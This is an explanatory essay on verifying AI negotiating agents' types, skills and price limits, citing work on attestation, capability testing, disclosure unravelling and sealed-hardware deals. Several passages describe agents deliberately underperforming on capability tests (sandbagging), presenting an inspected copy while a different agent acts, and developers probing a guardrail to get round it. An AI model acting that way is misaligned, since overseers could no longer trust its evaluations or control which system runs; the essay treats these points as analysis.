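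Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attestation to prove that an AI agent's replies had passed through a public safety filter. The hardware fingerprints the filter first, and the developer then loads the private agent as secret data. In their tests, verification caught all 10 attempts to alter the filter, all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered replies. This setup made responses 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. The server cost about 19 cents an hour, versus one cent for an ordinary one.

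The workshop could use the same design with a public program that blocks any offer above $700. The owner would then know that the block applied to every attested message. She still wouldn't know what else the agent had been told, because the fingerprint doesn't cover the private part. The agent might, for example, offer $700 plus a generous service contract, which the program would allow.

Jin and colleagues add that a dishonest developer can study the public filter and look for ways to get past it, so their method does not prove that an agent is safe. The customer also has to trust the cloud company that runs the hardware. In their experiments the agent and the filter called models on other companies' servers, and the attestation covered only the code that made those calls.

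Including the full instructions in the fingerprint and publishing them would rule out hidden orders but also reveal the workshop's maximum. A public program could instead read the private instructions inside the sealed environment and report only one fact about them, such as whether the maximum is below $850.

### What the agent can do

A customer can test an agent's skill by giving it a task with a known answer before entrusting it with a real one. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that markets for AI agents need such tests because agents find and call one another through protocols that let them list skills without evidence of how often they succeed. An unreliable agent can post the same list as a reliable one, so customers pay both the same price, which reflects average quality, and providers have no reason to spend money on reliability. George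 Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, where bad cars are called lemons.

In Mittal's model, an unreliable provider gains *g* if customers believe it is reliable. To keep up this pretence, it must pass tests and survive later checks, at an extra cost of *c*. If claims cost nothing and nobody checks them, customers cannot tell reliable providers from unreliable ones in any equilibrium. If *c* is greater than *g*, there is an equilibrium in which providers advertise honestly.

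A simulation illustrates the difference. Reliable providers completed 92% of tasks correctly and unreliable ones 55%. Without checks, nearly all providers stopped investing in reliability within a few rounds, and the success rate fell to 55%. When *c* was one and a half times *g*, the rate stayed near 92%. Mittal chose these numbers, and no language model took part, so the simulation shows how the theory works but does not test it.

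Independent examiners could save each customer from having to run its own tests. Mittal suggests that examiners publish reproducible results and post a deposit, which they lose if a repeat test shows they inflated a score. They might still collude with providers or choose tests in the providers' favour. A provider could also pass with one model and then switch to a cheaper one, so test results should expire whenever the model changes.

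Passing a test shows that an agent had the skill when it took the test, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacked the skill, because a capable agent can fail on purpose.

### Whether an inspected copy is the agent in use

If the workshop handed over a copy of its agent, the owner could run it through a thousand simulated negotiations and learn how readily it concedes. Some writers hope that advanced AI systems will build trust this way. But the workshop could hand over an agent that concedes readily and send a different one to negotiate.

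Attestation can partly verify an agent's type. The owner takes a fingerprint of the copy she tested, and the hardware confirms that the fingerprint of the agent sending the messages matches it. This works only if the fingerprint covers everything that affects the agent's behaviour, including its instructions, and if the agent accepts no new instructions once bargaining starts.

Even then, the workshop might have other agents that the owner has not seen, and could send one under another name if the first failed to get a good price. This problem would matter much more between powerful AI systems. A system could let a rival examine it completely while a modified copy waited offline, ready to start on a set date. A third party could host both sides' agents and record what they do, but it could not rule out copies on machines it does not control.

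A true copy of an AI system that pursues its own goals at least contains the valuation the other side wants to know, but a copy of the workshop's agent contains only what the workshop has told it.

### Why a proven instruction does not prove a limit

Even if the owner has perfect proof that the workshop's agent has the instruction "pay at most $700", she cannot conclude that the workshop's limit is $700. A workshop with a limit of $1,000 can give its agent the same instruction at no cost and produce the same proof.

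The instruction may even suggest that the workshop would pay more. Suppose the owner's own limit could be anything from $500 to $1,000, and that she asks for the whole of any maximum she can verify. A workshop with a limit of $700 gains nothing by proving this, because it would pay exactly what the lathe is worth to it. If its limit is *v* and it proves a maximum of *m*, its expected gain is

(*v* − *m*)(*m* − 500)/500,

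which is largest when *m* is halfway between $500 and *v*. In this model, therefore, a workshop that proves a maximum of $700 has a limit of $900. A workshop with a limit of $1,000 proves a maximum of $750, the same figure as its best final offer in the first example, and a quarter of the gains from trade is lost again. The proof gives the workshop a credible way to commit itself, much like sending an unyielding agent, but it does not separate workshops that cannot pay more from those that would rather not.

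**Binding spending limits** do not close this gap. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, distinguishes an agent's capability, meaning what it can do, from its authorisation, meaning what the rules permit it to do. An account with only $700 in it limits the agent's authorisation however the agent reasons, but the workshop can add money to the account or send another agent. If the platform prevents both, it enforces the $700 limit even if the lathe is worth $1,000 to the workshop. The trade then fails if the lathe's owner won't accept less than $800.

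Penalties can deter lies that someone can discover. An agent that exaggerates its skill will eventually give a wrong answer. But if a workshop understates the most it would pay for a lathe and gets one cheaply, the purchase doesn't show what it would have paid. The platform might become suspicious if, a week later, the workshop bought a similar lathe for $900, though its needs could have changed. If such evidence turned up after one lie in twenty, deterring a lie worth $100 would take a penalty of $2,000, and some honest workshops whose needs had changed would end up paying it.

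Reputation depends on the same missing evidence. Each purchase proves that the workshop was willing to pay at least that price on that day, but not that it would have refused a higher one. Refusals are more informative if the workshop gives up a worthwhile trade by refusing, which is how delay reveals types.

### Evidence that only some types can produce

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied partial verification in 1986, where each type can get away with some false claims but not others. *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) adapts an example from Green and Laffont with three types, in which the first can pass as the second, the second as the third, and the third as the first.

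Suppose firm 1 holds certificates A and B, firm 2 holds B and C, and firm 3 holds C and A. A platform accepts A as proof of being firm 1, B as proof of being firm 2, and C as proof of being firm 3. It wants to give a discount to firms 1 and 2 only. If it gives the discount to any firm that shows A or B, firm 3 gets it by showing A. If it accepts only B, only firms 1 and 2 get it, but firm 1 has to pass as firm 2.

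The revelation principle fails here, because the platform cannot get the result it wants by rewarding honest claims. Green and Laffont found a condition that restores the principle, which is that if one type can pass as a second, and the second can pass as a third, then the first can also pass as the third.

The platform could also ask each firm for everything it holds, since only firm 1 has both A and B. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) assumes that parties can present all their evidence in this way, and describes each piece of evidence by the set of types that could present it. For example, a house deed in someone's name proves that the person is one of the types who own a house. A person who shows no deed may not own a house or may have chosen not to show the deed.

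They prove that in some problems a decision maker gains nothing by promising in advance how she will respond to evidence. Suppose a platform has one free delivery slot and wants to give it to the firm that needs it most. Firms with a great need show whatever proof they have, and if they have none, no promise can help the platform identify them. Firms with little need would prove it only in return for a better chance of getting the slot, but the platform wants that proof so that it can give them a worse chance.

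This result requires all types of a party to rank the outcomes in the same order, or in exactly the opposite order, so it does not extend to bargaining over a price. Buyers with limits of $1,000 and $700 both prefer paying $600 to paying $800, but only the buyer with the $1,000 limit prefers paying $800 to not buying.

Ball and Kattwinkel study tests that catch some false claims and miss others. For example, a seller who offers a student discount may check a student card or a university email address. Such a check can help with sorting even if it misses many false claims. In the sorted market described at the beginning, workshops with limits of $900 to $1,000 buy at $800, and those with limits of $750 to $850 buy at $700. A workshop with a limit of $900 gains $100 in its own group and would gain $200 in the cheaper one. If it has at most an even chance of passing the check for the cheaper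 group, and cannot trade if it fails, it gains nothing on average by lying. Workshops with higher limits have even less reason to lie.

Without a check, the platform could deter these lies by randomly refusing half of the trades in the cheaper group. A check makes those refusals unnecessary if the workshops that belong in that group always pass it.

When the seller sets the prices, she takes more of the gains as the test improves. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a lathe costs its owner $200 and the workshop's limit is either $1,000 or $600. If high-limit workshops can pass as low-limit ones a quarter of the time, the owner can charge $600 to those that pass the test and $900 to those that admit to a high limit. A high-limit workshop gains $100 on average either way, and every workshop buys a lathe. With a perfect test, the owner could charge $1,000 instead of $900. Ball and Kattwinkel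 show more generally that as tests improve, the best outcome for the seller moves smoothly from the one without verification to one in which she takes all the gains.

### Abilities can be hidden but not faked

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, base a theory of AI agents on one-sided imitation. A system that can solve a difficult problem can pretend that it can't, but a system that can't solve it is unable to fake the ability. This asymmetry satisfies Green and Laffont's condition, so a designer can again rely on rules that reward honest reports.

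Whether these rules help depends on what the designer would do with the information. Bergemann and colleagues consider a developer who tests an AI system before deciding how much freedom to give it. The system may underperform on purpose (sandbagging). If more capable systems have goals closer to the developer's, she wants to give high scorers more freedom. Capable systems then show what they can do, and in the model she does as well as if she had known each system's type. But if more capable systems have goals further from hers, she wants to restrict high scorers. Capable systems then hide their ability, and she can do no better than give every system the same permissions.

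Reservation values partly fit the premise, but buyers and sellers have the same incentives as capable systems that hide their ability. A workshop with $1,000 in the bank can prove that it is able to pay $1,000, or it can show only an account that holds $700. A workshop with only $700 cannot show $1,000. A buyer can therefore hide a high limit but, at least where money is the constraint, cannot fake one. Buyers want to fake a low limit, which the premise allows, because appearing to have a high one would raise the price. Similarly, a seller with a low cost can pass as one with a high cost.

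Evidence about an agent's type has little value if it prevents only lies that no agent wants to tell. Yoon (2026), in *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions*, proves a version of this for a seller who auctions one object to bidders with independent values. The most the seller can earn is the same whether bidders can only understate their values or can also overstate them.

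Yoon's theorem concerns an auctioneer's revenue, but securing every worthwhile trade also remains impossible under one-sided imitation, for a similar reason. In Myerson's example with two types on each side, the problem came from the $100 buyer posing as the $20 buyer and the $0 seller posing as the $80 seller, and both lies are still possible. The general calculation of the rents needed to secure every worthwhile trade also relies only on buyers who understate their valuations and sellers who overstate theirs.

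Tests of skill are not a model for tests of limits. In Mittal's terms, *c* is high for a false claim of skill because the agent has to pass tests that are too hard for it. A buyer who falsely claims a low limit doesn't have to do anything difficult, so *c* stays near zero unless the claim also makes the buyer miss some worthwhile trades.

### Records from outside the negotiation

A workshop with a low limit needs evidence that a workshop with a high limit could not produce. Often it must prove that it has no other money or no profitable orders that need the lathe. A few bank statements or contracts can't prove this, because the workshop may have left out the ones that matter. A lender that sees all the workshop's accounts and knows how much more the workshop could borrow might certify that it cannot raise more than $700. This would prove an upper limit, but only for a workshop whose limit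 depends on its funds.

An offer from a third party can be more useful because it doesn't require proving that something doesn't exist. Mao and colleagues give the example of a buyer who shows a seller a competing supplier's quote. If the workshop can buy an identical lathe elsewhere for $720, it has no reason to pay this owner more than $720, even if the lathe would earn it $1,000. Similarly, an owner with a firm bid of $850 from another buyer can prove that she would lose by selling for less. The quote must be genuine and still open, and the lathes must be alike. A friend could write a false quote, but an attested program could fetch a real one directly from the other supplier's website.

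Records of costs are harder to interpret. Mao and colleagues suggest that a supplier could tell a buyer what her raw materials cost. That figure is informative if she has to buy the materials to fill the order, although she may be hiding a discount. A published market price for steel would be better evidence than her invoice because she does not control it. The price an owner paid for a used lathe years ago is very weak evidence of what she would accept today, since she may have paid $900 and now be glad to get $300.

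Such records could narrow the gap between an agent's instructions and its principal's limit. The workshop could let an attested program calculate what the lathe would be worth to it from its orders, material prices and rival quotes, all supplied by outsiders, instead of telling its agent to pay at most $700. The program would then report only the workshop's class. This could work for a firm buying equipment to fill existing orders, but not for someone buying a painting, because no outside record shows how much a person likes it.

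## Whether an agent that can prove its type will do so

Suppose the workshop's agent can prove the most its principal would pay for the lathe, and has to decide whether to show the proof. A workshop with a high limit would rather keep quiet, because the owner could charge more after learning the limit. But if everyone knows that proof is available, the owner can infer from the agent's silence that the limit is high.

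### How silence reveals a limit

Suppose everyone knows that a lathe is worth $200 to its owner. A workshop wants to buy it, and the most it would pay, its limit, is $400, $700 or $1,000, with equal probability. The owner charges a price halfway between $200 and the average limit of workshops that show her the same evidence. If no workshop shows her anything, the average is $700 and the price is $450.

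A workshop with a limit of $400 can't buy at that price. If it proves its limit, it pays $300 and gains $100. Only the other two types now stay silent, and their limits average $850, so the price without proof rises to $525. The $700 workshop therefore does better by proving its limit too and paying $450. That leaves only the $1,000 workshop silent, so the owner knows its limit without proof and charges $600.

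Economists call this unravelling. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces the argument to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. A party can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it, and the other side assumes the worst about whatever is withheld. In the example, unravelling saves the $400 workshop's trade, which is worth $200. The $1,000 workshop pays $150 more than it would if nobody could prove anything, even though it discloses nothing.

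The result depends on how the owner sets her price. Ali and colleagues point out that a buyer who faces a take-it-or-leave-it price gains nothing by proving its exact limit, because the seller then charges that limit. The buyer may still gain by proving less. If the lathe is worth nothing to its owner and the workshop's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000, she charges $500 without evidence, and half of all workshops buy. Workshops with limits between $250 and $500 could instead prove only that they are in that range, those between $125 and $250 could prove only their own range, and so on downwards. The owner's best price for each group is then the lowest limit in it, so every workshop buys. Her average revenue rises from $250 to $333, and the workshops' average gain rises from $125 to $167. A workshop with a limit of $300 could prove that it can pay no more than $300,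 but the owner would then charge it $300 instead of $250.

Other patterns of disclosure are possible in the same market, and some are much worse. Ali and colleagues prove that voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any division of gains that a platform could achieve by labelling buyers. The earlier examples showed that these divisions range from the first best to outcomes in which many worthwhile trades fail. The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to disclose and infer.

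### Where unravelling stops

An agent may not prove its type if proof costs too much. In the example with three types of workshop, suppose a lender charges $90 to certify a limit. The $400 workshop buys the certificate and comes out $10 ahead. The $700 workshop would save only $75 by proving its limit, so neither it nor the $1,000 workshop buys a certificate, and both pay $525. If the certificate costs $120, the $400 workshop doesn't buy one and its trade fails, even though the two sides would have been $80 better off in total after paying the lender. The workshop pays the whole fee but receives only half of the gains from trade, so the owner might benefit from paying part of the fee.

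*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives a general condition for firms that disclose their value to a market: complete unravelling is possible only if no firm's cost of proving its value exceeds that value.

The owner may also doubt whether a silent workshop has any evidence. Suppose proof is free, but half of the workshops of each type keep no usable records. Workshops with records and limits of $400 or $700 still prove their limits. The silent workshops then have an average limit of $775, so a $1,000 workshop pays about $488 instead of $600. Workshops with limits of $400 and no records cannot afford that price, so their trades fail. A platform could prevent this by giving every member the same means of proof and making that fact public.

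Unravelling also requires the owner to understand what a workshop's silence implies. An agent that ignored that silence would keep asking $450 from every workshop that showed nothing.

### Litigants who can buy a forecast

The same reasoning applies to a lawsuit when either side can buy an AI forecast of the verdict. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) models this case, assuming that the forecast is always right and that its buyer can prove what it predicted. Suppose a plaintiff would receive $100,000 if she won, and a trial would cost her $5,000 and the defendant $35,000. Both think she has an even chance of winning. Without a forecast, they split the savings from avoiding a trial equally and settle for $65,000.

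If the defendant buys the forecast and it favours him, he shows it to the plaintiff and she drops the case. If it favours her, he keeps it to himself. But she knows he bought it, so she infers from his silence that it favours her, and they settle for $115,000. On average he pays $57,500, which saves him $7,500 at her expense.

Since both sides would learn the verdict anyway, they can save the price of the forecast by settling first. If the forecast costs $3,000, they settle for $59,000, which leaves each side $1,500 better off than if the defendant had bought it. Nobody buys the forecast, but its availability moves $6,000 from the plaintiff to the defendant. It doesn't reduce dispute costs, because the case would have settled without it.

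A forecast can prevent a trial when the parties disagree about the odds. Suppose the plaintiff puts her chances at 70% and the defendant puts them at 20%. She won't settle for less than $65,000 and he won't pay more than $55,000, so they go to court and spend $40,000. He estimates that a forecast would be worth up to $32,000 to him, and she estimates up to $15,500 for herself. If the forecast costs $20,000, he buys it, and the case ends without a trial whatever the forecast turns out to be.

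Gans notes that neither litigant in his model knows more than the other, so the forecast corrects overconfidence. A plaintiff who privately knows that her claim is weak poses a different problem. A forecast could help there only if it used facts that she could not withhold from it.

A litigant could also buy ten forecasts and show only the most favorable one. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a party that publicly commits to one test, then may run more in private and show only some of the results. If the other side is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the party can run, and hiding results would be tempting, the party does worse than if it could commit to running only the public test.

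### Disclosing only to a party that has committed itself

Evidence can reveal more than the type it is meant to prove. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of two states that may go to war over territory. Suppose the territory is worth $100 and war would cost each state $10. The second state has a 40% chance of being strong, in which case it would win 60% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and would win 30% of the time. The first state doesn't know whether the second is strong, so it offers $20. A weak state accepts, while a strong one fights and expects to net $50.

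A strong state could invite inspectors, and the first state would then offer it $50. But the inspectors would also see where the strong state's defences are weakest. An attack there would gain the first state $10 and cost the strong state $15. Without an inspection, the first state would have to guess which of two places to attack, and it doesn't try because a wrong guess would cost it $20. Inviting inspectors would therefore leave the strong state with $35 instead of $50, so it keeps its secret and they fight.

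Both states would gain if the strong state could open its bases to inspection only after the first state had committed to offer $60 and leave the weak point alone. The strong state would then get $60 instead of $50, and the first state would get $40 instead of the $30 it expects from war. A weak state couldn't pass the inspection, so it would still get $20. The commitment would be unnecessary if the strong state could prove its strength without showing its weak point, because it would then do so voluntarily.

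In the general version of the game, each party submits a program that can respond to the other parties' programs. The program decides whom to tell its party's type and what to do afterwards. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if it gives every type at least what that type could expect if the others set out to punish it.

For the lathe, both sides could submit a program that discloses its principal's limit only to an identical program, then trades at the midpoint of the two limits if the trade is worthwhile. A workshop with a limit of $1,000 and an owner with a limit of $700 would trade at $850. A side that submitted anything else would learn nothing and get no deal, so neither side gains by switching, and every worthwhile trade takes place. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because these programs can only disclose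 true limits or withhold them.

The assumptions are demanding. Each side must be able to verify the other's type, read its program and be sure that the program controls what it does. Both sides must also choose the same program. A program that gives the owner 90% of the gains can support an equilibrium as well as one that splits them equally, but if one side submits the first and the other submits the second, there is no deal.

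To avoid the need for identical programs, DiGiovanni and Clifton let the programs simulate each other and check whether the other would disclose and cooperate. Two such programs could go on simulating each other for ever, so each has a small probability *ε* of disclosing and cooperating regardless. This makes them slightly exploitable. If *u* is the largest payoff available in the game, a party that switches to another program gains at most

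*u* × (1/(1 − *ε*)² − 1),

which is about $20 if *u* is $1,000 and *ε* is 1%.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge in a later version of *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) that neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time had the necessary transparency and ability to commit, and that showing a program to the other side may expose the private information inside it. To prevent this exposure, they suggest that agents place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the programs decide. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's program refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

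### Sealed hardware and agents that forget

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, apply a similar idea to the sale of an invention. An inventor has to show an investor her invention to prove what it is worth, but he can then use it without paying. Suppose the invention is worth $100,000 with his backing and $40,000 to her alone. If nothing protects her, she keeps it secret, and they lose the $60,000 his backing would have added.

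In their scheme, each side sends an agent into a trusted execution environment, the sealed hardware described earlier. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and the two negotiate. The hardware releases the invention and the payment together if both agents accept a deal, and deletes the session if either refuses. With the figures above, the agents agree on $70,000, which splits the $60,000 equally.

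Real hardware has security flaws, so if a secret is valuable enough, the companies that run the hardware might risk a penalty to steal it. The inventor can then disclose only part of it. If the arrangement protects $60,000 of the $100,000, she sells that part for $42,000 and keeps the rest, which is worth $16,000 to her. Her total of $58,000 is more than the $40,000 she would have if she disclosed nothing. Stephenson and colleagues also allow for agents that make mistakes. A cap on what the buyer's agent can spend and a minimum price for the seller's agent preserve most of the gains.

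*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes this arrangement in instructions to a language model playing the seller's agent. A buyer could describe an unprotected server in the same words, so a seller's agent would have to check the hardware's attestation before disclosing anything.

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, ask more generally what parties could achieve if they could commit to forgetting. People cannot verifiably forget, and an ordinary program might keep a hidden copy, but sealed hardware could run an agent and then delete what it learned. In one example, two countries send generals to inspect each other's bases, negotiate the result of the war they would have fought, and then forget what they saw. This would also protect the strong state in the earlier example, because the inspectors would remember the terms of the deal but not the state's weak point.

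Even after deletion, a principal can work out information from the deal itself. If the owner knows that the agents trade at the midpoint and she receives $850 for a lathe worth $700 to her, she can calculate that the workshop's limit was $1,000. From a fixed price of $800, she could learn only that the limit was at least $800.

### Why a mediator's secrecy is not enough

A trusted mediator that never passes on what the agents tell it removes one reason to lie about private limits, the fear that the other side will exploit the information. But a principal still has reason to lie because its report affects the price.

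Suppose a sealed program takes a reported limit from each agent, trades at the midpoint if the buyer's limit is higher, and then deletes everything. This is the double auction analysed earlier, in which both sides shade their reports and some worthwhile trades fail. Neither side sees the other's report beforehand in an ordinary double auction either, so the added secrecy does not prevent these failures.

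DiGiovanni and Clifton make the same point about commitment. If parties can bind themselves but cannot verifiably disclose their types, the outcomes they reach must still be incentive compatible, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Inventors can avoid this problem with sealed hardware because the invention itself goes into the machine, where the buyer's agent can examine it. Stephenson and colleagues' investor has no private limit. A workshop's limit is only a number it types in, unless the program takes it from records the workshop doesn't control.

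Parties are more willing to hand over records that prove their type if those records will be kept secret. A workshop that will pay at most $1,000 would not want to show its order book to an owner who can set any price, but it might show it to a program that will charge $850 and then delete the order book.

A mediator can also act before bargaining starts, when principals choose their agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, consider mediators that ban some agents, subsidise others, recommend choices or control what the principals know. In one invented example, two firms bargain over a contract, and one uses a market-price tool that shifts bargaining power in its favour. Banning the tool raises the firms' combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47, but lowers the payoff of the firm that used it from 3.90 to 3.85. A platform could admit only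 agents that take their limits from verified records, which would also leave some principals worse off.

### What disclosure costs the principal

An agent that reveals its principal's limit to an opponent that is not bound to do the same can lose the principal's whole share of the gains. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measures this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over refunds, bills, deposits and sales. A fixed program plays the other side. If the agent states its principal's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and does not improve on it.

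A rule-based agent that never stated the limit captured 70% of the gains available to its principal. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the principal's share fell to zero and the agreement rate fell from 82% to 60%. Liu also added such a sentence to the opening messages of two small language models. In negotiations where a model reached a deal both with and without the sentence, and had not already revealed the limit, the principal's share fell by 30 to 32 percentage points.

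Models often make this mistake without any such intervention. The 17 open-weight models that Liu tested revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In a dispute over an internet bill, one agent asked for a credit of $165, then threatened a complaint if the company would not agree to at least $145, and the company's program gave it $145. Liu tried a software guard on one model. It stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not reduce disclosure, because it checked the agent's actions and not its messages.

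These losses are a worst case, because the program exploits every disclosure fully. *Used Car Salesbots?* found that language models often fail to do this. The program also believes any limit the agent states, while a shrewder opponent would dismiss a limit unless the agent proved it. A principal therefore risks more by proving its limit than by stating it, unless something restricts the price the other side can charge. The $400 workshop gained $100 from proof because the owner split the difference, but it would have gained nothing against Liu's program.

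Proving its limit can also hurt an agent in later deals. Suppose a workshop proves that its limit is $1,000 to get a lathe for $850, and later wants a second lathe from another owner, who values hers at $200. If she knows only that the workshop's limit is somewhere between $0 and $1,000, her best final offer is $600. If she has heard about the proof, she asks $1,000. The workshop gained $150 on the first lathe by disclosing its limit, but lost the $400 it would have gained on the second.

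Remembering a customer can also hurt a seller. In an example that Schlegel and Sun take from Wei Dai, a customer wants one item today and another tomorrow, and values each at the same amount, anywhere from $0 to $1,000. The items cost the seller nothing. If she remembers him, he knows that buying today will raise tomorrow's price, so he may wait. She charges $300 today, then $600 tomorrow if he bought and $300 if he didn't, and earns an average of $450 over the two days. If she can commit to forgetting him, she charges $500 each day and earns an average of $500 in total.

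The customer, however, does worse when the seller forgets. His average gain falls from $325 to $250, and total gains fall from $775 to $750 because fewer sales take place. A seller can therefore benefit from credibly forgetting even when it reduces the total gains from trade.

A platform that lets workshops delete their proven limits on request may not protect them either. A workshop has reason to keep a record that would get it lower prices, so a request for deletion suggests a high limit. The platform could delete every record automatically, but workshops with low limits could keep their own certificates and show them to the next owner, who would then infer that any workshop that showed her nothing had a high limit.
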